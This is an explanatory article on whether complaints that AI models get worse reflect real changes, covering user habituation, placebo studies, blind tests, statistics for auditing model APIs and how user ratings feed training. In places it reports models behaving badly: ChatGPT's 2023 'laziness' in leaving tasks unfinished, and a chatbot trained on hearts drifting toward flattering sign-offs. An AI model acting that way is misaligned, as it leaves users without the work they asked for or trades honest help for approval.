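In July 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had got worse, OpenAI's vice president of product, Peter Welinder, denied it and suggested that people who use the model more heavily "start noticing issues" they hadn't seen before (post reproduced in Digital Trends, *Study shows a downturn in OpenAI's GPT-4 response quality*, 2023). He called this a hypothesis and gave no data, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in its being true. He also asked users for examples and, according to The Decoder, said that one of them was a bug.

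The idea was hard to test because the models, the users and their questions all kept changing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) ruled out changes in the models by using only Chatbot Arena votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases or models with published weights. Voters on Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and can choose either one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

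The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of unchanged models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters preferred one answer, they still chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start of 2024.

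The researchers describe a vote with a simple rule. If the two answers have quality *a* and *b* in the voter's eyes, and the voter's minimum standard is *r*, then the voter rejects both when

max(a, b) < r

If voters' standard, *r*, rises, they reject more answers but still rank the models in the same order, which is what happened. The same would happen if voters started noticing more flaws, since *a* and *b* would both fall. Welinder's hypothesis is that voters did start noticing more flaws, but the votes can't distinguish this from a higher standard.

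Voters who stayed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, about the same rate as the whole group, so the change didn't come only from fussier people joining the site. Newcomers who arrived later were also more likely than earlier ones to reject both answers in a pair in their very first votes. They had presumably used other chatbots by then. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so standards seem to have risen gradually.

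Over the same period, the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. But voters were no happier with them, judging by how often they called both answers bad, which was 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

The most serious alternative explanation is that the questions got harder. The public data omit the questions but include their length, language, and labels for traits such as complexity and creativity. Accounting for these reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points, and it was still 1.30 points on easy English questions. But the labels are crude, and if voters had learned to ask trickier questions that defeated both models, they would have rejected more pairs without changing the ranking, just as they would if their standards had risen. Chen and colleagues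 calculate that, if the unmeasured features of questions mattered as much as the measured ones, questions would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the measured features do to account for the whole trend. Rising standards are therefore the better explanation, but harder questions could still account for some of the rise. The site also identifies voters by network address, so several people in one office may count as a single voter.

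Habituation of this kind is slow. A person who rejected 17 answers in 100 would reject about 19 a month later, which few people would notice. Habituation can explain why someone is less impressed after a year with the same model, but not why many people suddenly become angry on a particular day, or why users of GPT-6 Astra went from praise to complaints within days.

### Expectations and placebos

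Expectations can change much faster than habits, and placebos are a standard way for psychologists to study them. In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, given to patients who think it might work. The equivalent in computing is telling people that an AI is helping them when there isn't one.

In the first experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), participants all unscrambled the same 20 words without any help from an AI. One group was falsely told that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, and another that it would read their stress through the webcam. A third group was told they would get no help. The researchers recruited 369 people and analyzed the results of 255, excluding the rest mainly for failing questions about the instructions.

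People in the group with the mistake-based "AI" expected to do better than the group without help, and afterward they believed they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on expectations or on later beliefs. Actual scores were much the same in all three groups, from 68% to 71%.

The researchers analyzed data from 75 of the 100 people in the second experiment. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. This time the story raised people's expectations from about 21 puzzles solved without the "AI" to about 24 with it, and afterward they still rated their performance higher with it. They actually solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference of less than one puzzle.

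People can still expect an AI to help them after being told it is bad. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 66 people tell similar letters apart in a laboratory. They told about half that an AI would improve their performance, and the rest that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Once again there was no AI. Both groups expected to do better with it switched on. Averaged over estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 (71%) with the AI and 130 (65%) without. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without, and they responded about 7 milliseconds faster with it.

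Only 27 of the 64 people in the final sample fully believed in the AI when asked at the end, so the results may understate the effect of a convincing description. Some participants may also have skimmed the negative description. In an online follow-up, the researchers gave 95 people that description and made half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The people in that half no longer expected the AI to increase their number of correct answers, though they still thought it would make them faster. So people can stay optimistic about AI after reading a negative description, but they are less optimistic if they have read it carefully.

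Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) used a working AI, in a study of 365 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose between two versions of a made-up model called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw energy labels, which gave the five-star version a poor F and the three-star version a good B. With the labels, 39.3% chose the more efficient three-star version, compared with 4.7% without them. Both versions were actually GPT-4o mini.

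Among the 173 people who saw the energy labels, those who picked the efficient version were less satisfied (median 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the quality of its answers lower (5.00 against 5.33). Both effects were modest (*r* = 0.26 for satisfaction and 0.27 for quality). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had picked five stars would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

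The study can't show that the "eco-friendly" label itself lowered anyone's opinion. Participants chose their own version, and people who pick an energy-saving model may be harder to please for other reasons. The efficient version also had two fewer stars.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by assigning people at random. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described it accurately or presented it as a better or worse model. Someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. Before starting, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present.

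The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, not on how it was described. However, the quality scores came from an AI judge, whose ratings agreed only modestly with those of human raters, and the human raters agreed just as modestly with one another. The description did affect how people worked. When inventing funny acronyms, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more messages, wrote shorter ones, and stayed closer to the model's wording.

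The experiment shows one way a heavily advertised model can seem to decline. People who had been promised too much thought less of the model by the end of the session, although it hadn't changed. Even people who had read an accurate description were slightly less impressed afterward. How well participants did on the tasks didn't predict how their opinions changed, but whether the model had met their expectations did. The link with expectations is partly true by definition, since someone who says a model fell short will usually rate it lower.

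A user who hears that a model has been nerfed is in a similar position to the participants in this experiment who thought they had a weaker model. Those participants came to think better of the model as they used it, which suggests that a false rumor should influence users less as they keep using the model. But the sessions were short, and no participants were reading new complaints between tasks.

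### Blind comparisons

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people said the new model was colder. Rahimzadeh and colleagues quote one user who had relied on GPT-4o for critiques of fiction and wrote that "the depth is just gone". Because the model had changed, this case is a useful check on how much expectations can explain. If expectations explained every complaint, users would stop seeing a difference once the models' names were hidden.

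Surge AI ran the more careful of two blind tests. It sells human evaluations and training data to AI labs but says it paid for this study itself. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations about personal matters, such as life advice or venting, and compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, and 9% were ties.

Leaving out ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of some 770 comparisons. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight if people liked the models equally, so the result doesn't show the "clear preference" that Surge AI reports. The evaluators' more specific judgments are better evidence. They found GPT-4o too flattering in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. They often found both models robotic, but GPT-5 more so. The difference in manner that users complained about was therefore real, and the evaluators noticed it without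 being told which model they were using. They disagreed about whether it was an improvement. One felt that GPT-4o understood their emotional state like a friend, while another wanted practical advice and found its reassurance excessive.

The other test was an anonymous developer's website, which showed visitors pairs of answers and then told them which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results favored GPT-5. These people were self-selected, and some had seen only five pairs. Over five pairs, a visitor with no preference would have a 37.5% chance of picking the same model at least four times, and might well conclude that they preferred it.

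The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to guess which was which. That made the models harder to identify but the test less relevant, since GPT-4o's emojis and expansive style were part of what people missed. Surge AI didn't change the models' style, so some of its evaluators may have recognized GPT-4o. Any blind test of a model's personality has this problem, because the style being judged can also reveal which model it is.

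Neither test covered programming or other technical work well enough to settle complaints about it. But the tests rule out the claim that users who preferred the old model were simply imagining a difference.

### Rumor

In 2023, the Hacker News user behnamoh posted *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, writing that GPT-4 had become much faster but produced buggier code and shallower analysis. The post received 947 points. With that title, behnamoh invited anyone who had recently been disappointed to say so.

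A post like this also changes how closely readers check their next answers. Suppose one in five of a model's answers contains a mistake, and a programmer normally checks half of the answers closely enough to find it. The programmer will notice mistakes in 10% of the answers. If the programmer then reads that the model has got worse and starts checking every answer that closely, they will find real mistakes in 20%, even though the model makes them no more often than before.

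Memory can also make an unchanged model seem worse. A failure that a programmer would have shrugged off last month now seems like part of a pattern, while a success doesn't seem worth mentioning. According to Scientific American, some enthusiasts took a 2023 Stanford and Berkeley study of GPT-4 as proof of what they had already noticed. But much of the change the study measured was in how the model behaved, not in what it could do.

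The original post may still have been right. behnamoh had noticed a change in speed, which is easier to judge than quality, and suggested trying GPT-4 through another company's service to see whether it did better there. GPT-4's June version did worse than the March version on some tasks. A rumor can start with a correct observation, and people can then add many unrelated failures to it.

### How much does a wave of complaints prove?

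Complaints are evidence of a decline only to the extent that they are more common when there is one. Suppose that before reading anything, an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has got worse in a given month. If it really has, a wave of complaints is 90% likely. If it hasn't, luck, habituation and rumor still produce a wave 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a real decline after a wave is

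(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

The complaints have nearly tripled the probability that the model changed, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. But it's still much more likely that nothing changed.

Now suppose that the observer finds a separate piece of evidence that is ten times likelier if the decline is real, such as a drop on a set of tasks that someone had been running every day since before the complaints began. It is easiest to combine the two using odds. The original 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The complaints multiply the odds by 3 (90% divided by 30%), and the new evidence multiplies them by 10:

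(1/19) × 3 × 10 = 30/19, or about 61%

These inputs are invented, and the one that matters most is how often people complain when nothing is wrong:

| Chance of a wave of complaints with no decline | Chance of a real decline after a wave | After the separate evidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 30% | 14% | 61% |
| 60% | 7% | 44% |
| 80% | 6% | 37% |

On a forum where people complain after every release, another wave of complaints is almost no evidence that the model got worse, but complaints from a small team that rarely makes them would be worth stopping work to investigate.

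Each post counts as a new piece of evidence only if the posts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the model declined, one person's post doesn't change the chance that another person will post. If the posts were independent and each complaint tripled the odds of a decline, five would raise the probability from 5% to 93%, and a thousand would make it practically certain. But a user who writes "same here" after reading a popular thread might have done so whether or not the model had changed. That post, like each of the next 900 like it, multiplies the odds by about 1.

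Most posts fall somewhere in between, because people who read the thread may also have had failures of their own. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a group of equally correlated ones is worth when estimating an average:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of observations and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them. For a thousand posts with a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives about ten. Another thousand posts would add almost nothing, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is ten here. A few reports would add much more if they came from people who used the model for different work, kept records from before it supposedly changed and hadn't seen the thread.

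## How can outsiders detect a real change?

The most direct way to find out whether a model has got worse is to give it similar tasks before and after the suspected change and compare how many it gets right. This takes more tasks than most people would guess. The number needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. A test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (its significance level), and it should catch a real change 80% of the time (its power). A fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 tasks per period, a fall to 70% takes about 290, and a fall to 77% takes about 2,900. A developer who gives the model five tasks a day could confirm the first with 16 days of records from each side of the change. Confirming the last would take about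 19 months on each side.

Repeating the same tasks makes a real change much easier to detect. Suppose the model always solves 70% of them, never solves 10%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its overall success rate is 80%, but only the last group's results vary by chance when the tester reruns the set. If a change cuts success on that group from 50% to 35%, the overall rate falls to 77%, and about 830 runs per period are enough to detect it. A tester who ran only the uncertain tasks would need about 170, but would miss a fault that broke tasks the model used to solve every time.

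### Daily trackers

Some outsiders run tests like this and publish the results. The tracker Marginlab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* (2026), a day's score has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and to 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks.

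A real fall of exactly 13.8 points would go unnoticed about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. To be detected 80% of the time, a fall has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, which is about 20 points with a day of data, 7 with a week and 3.3 with a month. The word limits that lowered Claude Code's score on one evaluation by 3% lasted four days. This tracker runs 200 tasks in four days, which gives a threshold of about 7 points, so it would almost certainly have missed their effect.

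Daily checks at the 5% level will produce about 18 false alarms a year for an unchanged model, half of them apparent declines. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plots each day's pass rate against the previous day's, with a 90% interval around it. Even if neither program had changed, about one in ten of those intervals would miss the true rate. The difference between two days' scores is also about 1.4 times as noisy as either score alone.

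*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating monitoring as a search for the moment when a stream of results changes. An old method of this kind, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfall:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + expected passes − actual passes − k)

Here *k* is a small allowance for bad luck, and the tester raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit chosen to make false alarms rare. If a tracker expects 30 passes a day and *k* is 1, then successive days with 27, 28 and 26 passes raise *S* from 0 to 2, 3 and then 6. None of those days would look remarkable alone, but another week of similar results would look remarkable.

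The choice of tasks matters too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, for example because hidden tests check for something the instructions never mention. These tasks are broken on both dates, so they won't create a false decline, but they can make a real one harder to detect. If no model can pass 30% of the tasks, a 10-point fall on the rest lowers the overall score by only 7 points. Marginlab says it uses a curated subset, which may have fewer broken tasks.

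Most trackers stay small because of cost. A project called DailyBench spent $5 a day to test five models four times a day on a general benchmark, and stopped after 40 days.

### Comparing the answers themselves

A right-or-wrong score throws away most of what an answer contains. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the text itself, and ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Their method works like this:

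1. Choose about 25 prompts. Collect ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service under test, at the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count the matches.
3. Compute a distance: average matches within the trusted set, plus average matches within the tested set, minus twice the average matches between the sets. If the models are the same, this should be close to zero.
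4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, many times, and recompute the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

Meta has published Llama's weights, so a tester can run the trusted copy on their own machine. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do that with Claude or GPT-6, so a tester has to use answers saved earlier from the same service. Someone who becomes suspicious only after a decline and has saved no answers can't run the test.

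In simulations, the method detected a swap between unrelated models every time, and a swap between two similar Llama models about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. These included all of Perplexity's endpoints, and the answers from its Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5's did.

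A dishonest provider could notice someone sending the same odd prompt ten times and send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. For every prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model. The tester then uses the local copy to score all 101 answers by how far down its list of likely next tokens each chosen token ranked. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place among the 101 scores, so its places over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A different model's answers bunch up towards one end.

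The rank test was good at detecting hidden instructions meant to make a model misbehave, and fairly good at detecting models quantized to 4 bits. Like Gao and colleagues' matching method, it rarely detected 8-bit versions. The rank test was more robust in one live case. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the matching method found a difference every time, while the rank test mostly found none. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the difference mostly disappeared.

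### Watching a single token

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These reveal much more than the text does, because a model's confidence in a word can change even when it still chooses that word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities. These vary between requests because of the rounding effects that Thinking Machines described, so the researchers average them over many requests and compare two periods with the same kind of shuffling test. In the laboratory, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training.

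However, few of the models that power users argue about provide log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't either.

The other approach, B3IT, needs only the model's text output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) take the idea of testing only uncertain tasks to its limit by looking for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each half the time. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 51 to 49, and a tester would need about 25,000 answers from each period to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the same update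 makes the split more than 99 to 1, which a tester could detect from a handful of answers.

To find prompts whose likeliest first tokens are nearly tied, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Rounding makes near-ties common enough for this to work, although exact ties should be almost impossible. The tester samples about five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each first token normally appears, then later samples each prompt three times. If a prompt that used to produce two different first tokens now produces only one, something has probably changed.

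| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Accuracy in controlled tests | Found on live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus a trusted copy or saved answers | Under $1 an audit; about $146 a year if hourly | 77% median power against quantized and watermarked models | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed, summer 2024 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus the model's weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers an audit | 39–64% average power against 4-bit versions, 5–13% against 8-bit | 2 of 4 services differed |
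| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year, hourly | 92% | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| B3IT | The first word of each answer | $2.20 a year, hourly | 90% | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The last two accuracy figures give the chance that the method rates an altered copy of a model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would get 50%. On a set of deliberately tiny alterations, model equality testing reached only 67%. The rank test's power is averaged across shares of swapped requests from 0% to 100%.

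Some of the live findings have outside support. One of the eight changes that B3IT found matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The 37 suspected changes are harder to confirm. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

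This is weak evidence for the popular theories about the big labs. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, mostly served by companies that hadn't made them, and the researchers found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. B3IT's live trial covered only cheap endpoints. Users of hosted open models have good reason to suspect unannounced changes, but Claude and ChatGPT subscribers can't infer much from those users' experience.

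### A difference is not a decline

These tests can show that answers have changed, but not that they've got worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between services' answers with the gap in their accuracy on programming problems. They found only a moderate link, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. In one comparison, two versions of Llama were far apart although both did very badly, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. A large distance could also mean that the provider had fixed something.

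A more sensitive test is more likely to flag trivial changes, so an alarm by itself is weaker evidence that the model got worse. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a difference in how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probabilities as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. Users concerned about quality would then need to run a benchmark large enough to detect the loss they're worried about.

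Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. They choose their own temperature, discourage repetition to different degrees, and add default system prompts, often without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these choices from secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. The idea is that a serving choice shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few very strange ones.

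The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is under that model, compared with the level expected for the model's own output. The tester then picks the single temperature that brings the average excess surprise to zero, which accounts for most legitimate differences, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The tester repeats this procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most lenient result as the alarm threshold.

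On 26 endpoints the researchers had classified as honest, the method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Using 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and a few minutes of local computing, it caught a provider swapping one request in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The two older text-based tests, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never caught it in the settings where the researchers compared them. This suggests that some earlier findings of "a different model" could have reflected a different configuration.

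The new method also has limits. When answers were long, it almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model served by its own developer. It usually flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, but it passed several providers that use 4-bit weights. The result also depends on which changes testers decide in advance to count as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left the repetition settings off their list, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 27%.

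### Changes that never reach the API

Even an hourly audit of the API would have found nothing wrong during the Claude Code dispute of spring 2026, because the changes that Anthropic reported were all in its own products. It's better to test the program people use. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab always runs the latest release of Claude Code with the latest model. Its score therefore covers both, but a fall could come from either. To find out which, a tester could run an old release and the new one with the same pinned model on the same day. If the new release does worse, the program or its instructions are the likely cause.

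Even this would have missed the worst of the Claude Code bugs, which appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. An automated benchmark normally starts each task in a fresh session and runs without breaks. Records of real work, such as Laurenzo's session logs, do include idle sessions, but the work changes from week to week. A tester who sets the effort level explicitly, as good practice suggests, will also miss a change in the default.

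Staged rollouts and A/B tests are harder still to detect, because the tester's account may not be in the affected group. If a company gives a new version to 10% of its users, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing it. With ten independent accounts, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets the new version, but the tester would then have to notice a decline in one account out of ten. Anthropic said its three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so the result looked like broad but inconsistent decline.

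The API isn't always a clean baseline either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, developers complained that OpenAI adds the date and its own instructions to their requests. The instructions one of them posted covered formatting, length and tone. A hidden date would change the prompt every day, so a test built on near-ties could falsely report a change in the model.

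### Asking the model

Asking a model what it is or whether it has got worse is not a reliable way to detect a change. Cai and colleagues asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or whether they had been quantized less than 5% of the time. Otherwise, they often refused or made up numbers. When the researchers added a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

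The name a model gives for itself usually comes from its training or its system prompt, neither of which shows what the server is running. The model also has no memory of how well it performed last month. If it would answer yes to "have you been nerfed?" 60% of the time whether or not it had been, a yes should not change the user's opinion.

A model may be able to repeat a setting that appears in its hidden instructions. If so, a specific number, such as the "juice" value that GPT-5.6 Sol's users reported, would be better evidence than the model's opinion of itself. The evidence would be stronger if many fresh sessions gave the same number and it changed everywhere on the same day.

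### The winter break test

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the behavior wasn't intentional. One theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and was copying them.

The developer Rob Lynch tested this through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with a system prompt that put the date in either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers had a mean length of 4,298 and the December answers 4,086, about 5% shorter. If the date made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries.

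Lynch's result looked like confirmation, and in one respect it was better evidence than most complaints, because Lynch changed only one thing. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow the bell curve that Lynch's statistical test assumes. The objection is fair, but it probably matters little with 477 answers in each group, and a shuffling test would avoid the assumption.

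The bigger weakness is that all 954 answers were to one task, so they are good evidence about that task but very little evidence about others, where December might make answers longer. Lynch also compared only two months. Small changes to a prompt often change the answer, so April and October might have differed by 5% too, and nobody would have taken that as evidence of a seasonal effect. Length is a poor measure of the unfinished work users were complaining about, since a slightly shorter program can still be complete. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* correctly called the theory unproven.

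A failed attempt to repeat the experiment wouldn't necessarily have settled whether the effect was real either. By Lynch's figures, a repeat would need about 140 answers per month for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the same size. With 80 per month, it would miss such an effect 44% of the time. A better test would use dozens of different tasks, cover all twelve months, and count how often the model left the work unfinished.

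## How do users' beliefs bias the feedback used in training?

If users wrongly believe that a company has weakened its model, and the company trains on their ratings, their belief could change the model.

No published study appears to follow a nerfing rumor all the way into a model's training data. But researchers and companies have measured many of the steps separately, and their results give a fairly good idea of when such a rumor would do harm.

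### How users give feedback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one way a company can learn what users think of an answer. The last column below is a guess at how a user who suspects the model has gotten worse might behave.

| Channel | What the company may infer | What a suspicious user might do |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | Give a thumbs-down to an acceptable answer |
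| Choice between two answers | One answer was better | Pick the longer one because it seems to show more effort |
| Written report | Something specific went wrong | Describe a theory instead of the fault |
| Copying an answer or keeping its code | The answer was useful | Check more closely and keep less |
| Retrying or rephrasing | The first answer failed | Retry sooner |
| Switching to another model | The question needed a different model | Switch as a precaution |
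| Continuing or leaving | The user was interested, or had finished, or had given up | Leave for a competitor |

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the thought, time and social awkwardness involved. Anger can lead people to give feedback when they otherwise wouldn't. For example, if 2% of a service's users normally rate answers and a rumor prompts another 1% to start, the newcomers will make up a third of the raters, and most of them will be unhappy.

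Companies therefore also train on behavior, which is much more plentiful. The code editor Cursor has a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Even mouse movements contain some information about what people prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded where people pointed and looked while they read chatbots' answers. Using these recordings, they correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 55% from the text alone.

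Behavior is hard to interpret, though. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model helped simulated shoppers and was trained each night on the conversations that seemed to have gone well. Some shoppers gave up politely and thanked the model for trying. In three of five runs, the system mistook between one and three of these goodbyes for successes on the first night. In those three runs, nearly every conversation the model learned from was a failed attempt, and its score on a daily exam fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. A large company's training wouldn't be this fragile, because it uses far more than three conversations, but the company has to make the same kind of guess about why someone left.

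A user's expectations can affect their behavior as well as their ratings. Morabito and colleagues led some people to expect a more capable model than they got. The researchers think these people sent extra messages because they kept trying to get something the model couldn't deliver. A company that treated every extra message as a sign of interest would have misread their frustration.

### From a heart to a changed model

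The most complete public account of how reactions change a model comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can leave on an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get one. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers labeled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They assembled a million examples and increased the share with hearts to 10%, so that there would be enough to learn from.
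2. They trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts what people will like. It read up to ten turns of the conversation, the latest message and the answer, and estimated the chance of a heart.
3. A larger model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it toward the answer with the highest score. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
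4. They gave the three resulting versions to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts.

The version trained with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without them. The version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more, which is still only about 1.3 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. But the models' helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat, and their tone became more "positive and bubbly".

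The method also had unwanted effects. People often leave a heart as a friendly end to a conversation, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began closing its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

So a reaction that few people give can measurably change a model that millions use. Han and colleagues didn't ask these people what they believed about Meta or its model, so their study can't show whether those beliefs made any difference.

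### Liking an answer and deciding to rate it

A rating depends on whether the user liked the answer and on whether they bothered to say so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as a product, using copying as their example:

copied = liked × acted

Each term is 1 or 0. An answer gets copied only if the user liked it and was also inclined to copy. The company can see the result but neither of the two causes. If it treats every uncopied answer as a bad one, it will make a great many mistakes. For example, if 90% of answers are good and users copy a fifth of the good ones, then 88% of the uncopied answers are good too:

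(0.9 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

How likely people are to act also depends on the task. They often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy part of a friendly chat, even if they enjoyed it. A reward model that didn't account for this could wrongly score the chat lower.

A rumor can change how inclined users are to rate answers, even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them good, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 10% of the bad ones. The company receives 18 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 64% of the ratings are positive.

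Then users hear that the company has nerfed the model, although it is exactly as good as before. They now give a thumbs-down to 20% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. The company still gets 18 thumbs-up but gets 29 thumbs-down, so only 38% of the ratings are positive.

Ten of the 19 additional thumbs-down are on bad answers that users would previously have ignored, so the company has learned about more real faults because of the rumor. The other nine are on good answers, and a reward model trained on them will wrongly learn to score such answers lower.

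Wang and colleagues propose a way to correct for users' decisions about whether to react to an answer. Their method estimates the chance that a user liked the answer and the chance that they were inclined to react, and uses these to work out how likely each silent user is to have been satisfied. They prove that it recovers users' true preferences on average if these estimates are right. They tested it on existing sets of ratings, with simulated decisions about whether to react. But the method uses the text of the prompt and the answer, which wouldn't normally show that a rumor started on Tuesday. A company would have to add the date, or some measure of how angry its users were that week.

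### When a bad mood cancels out

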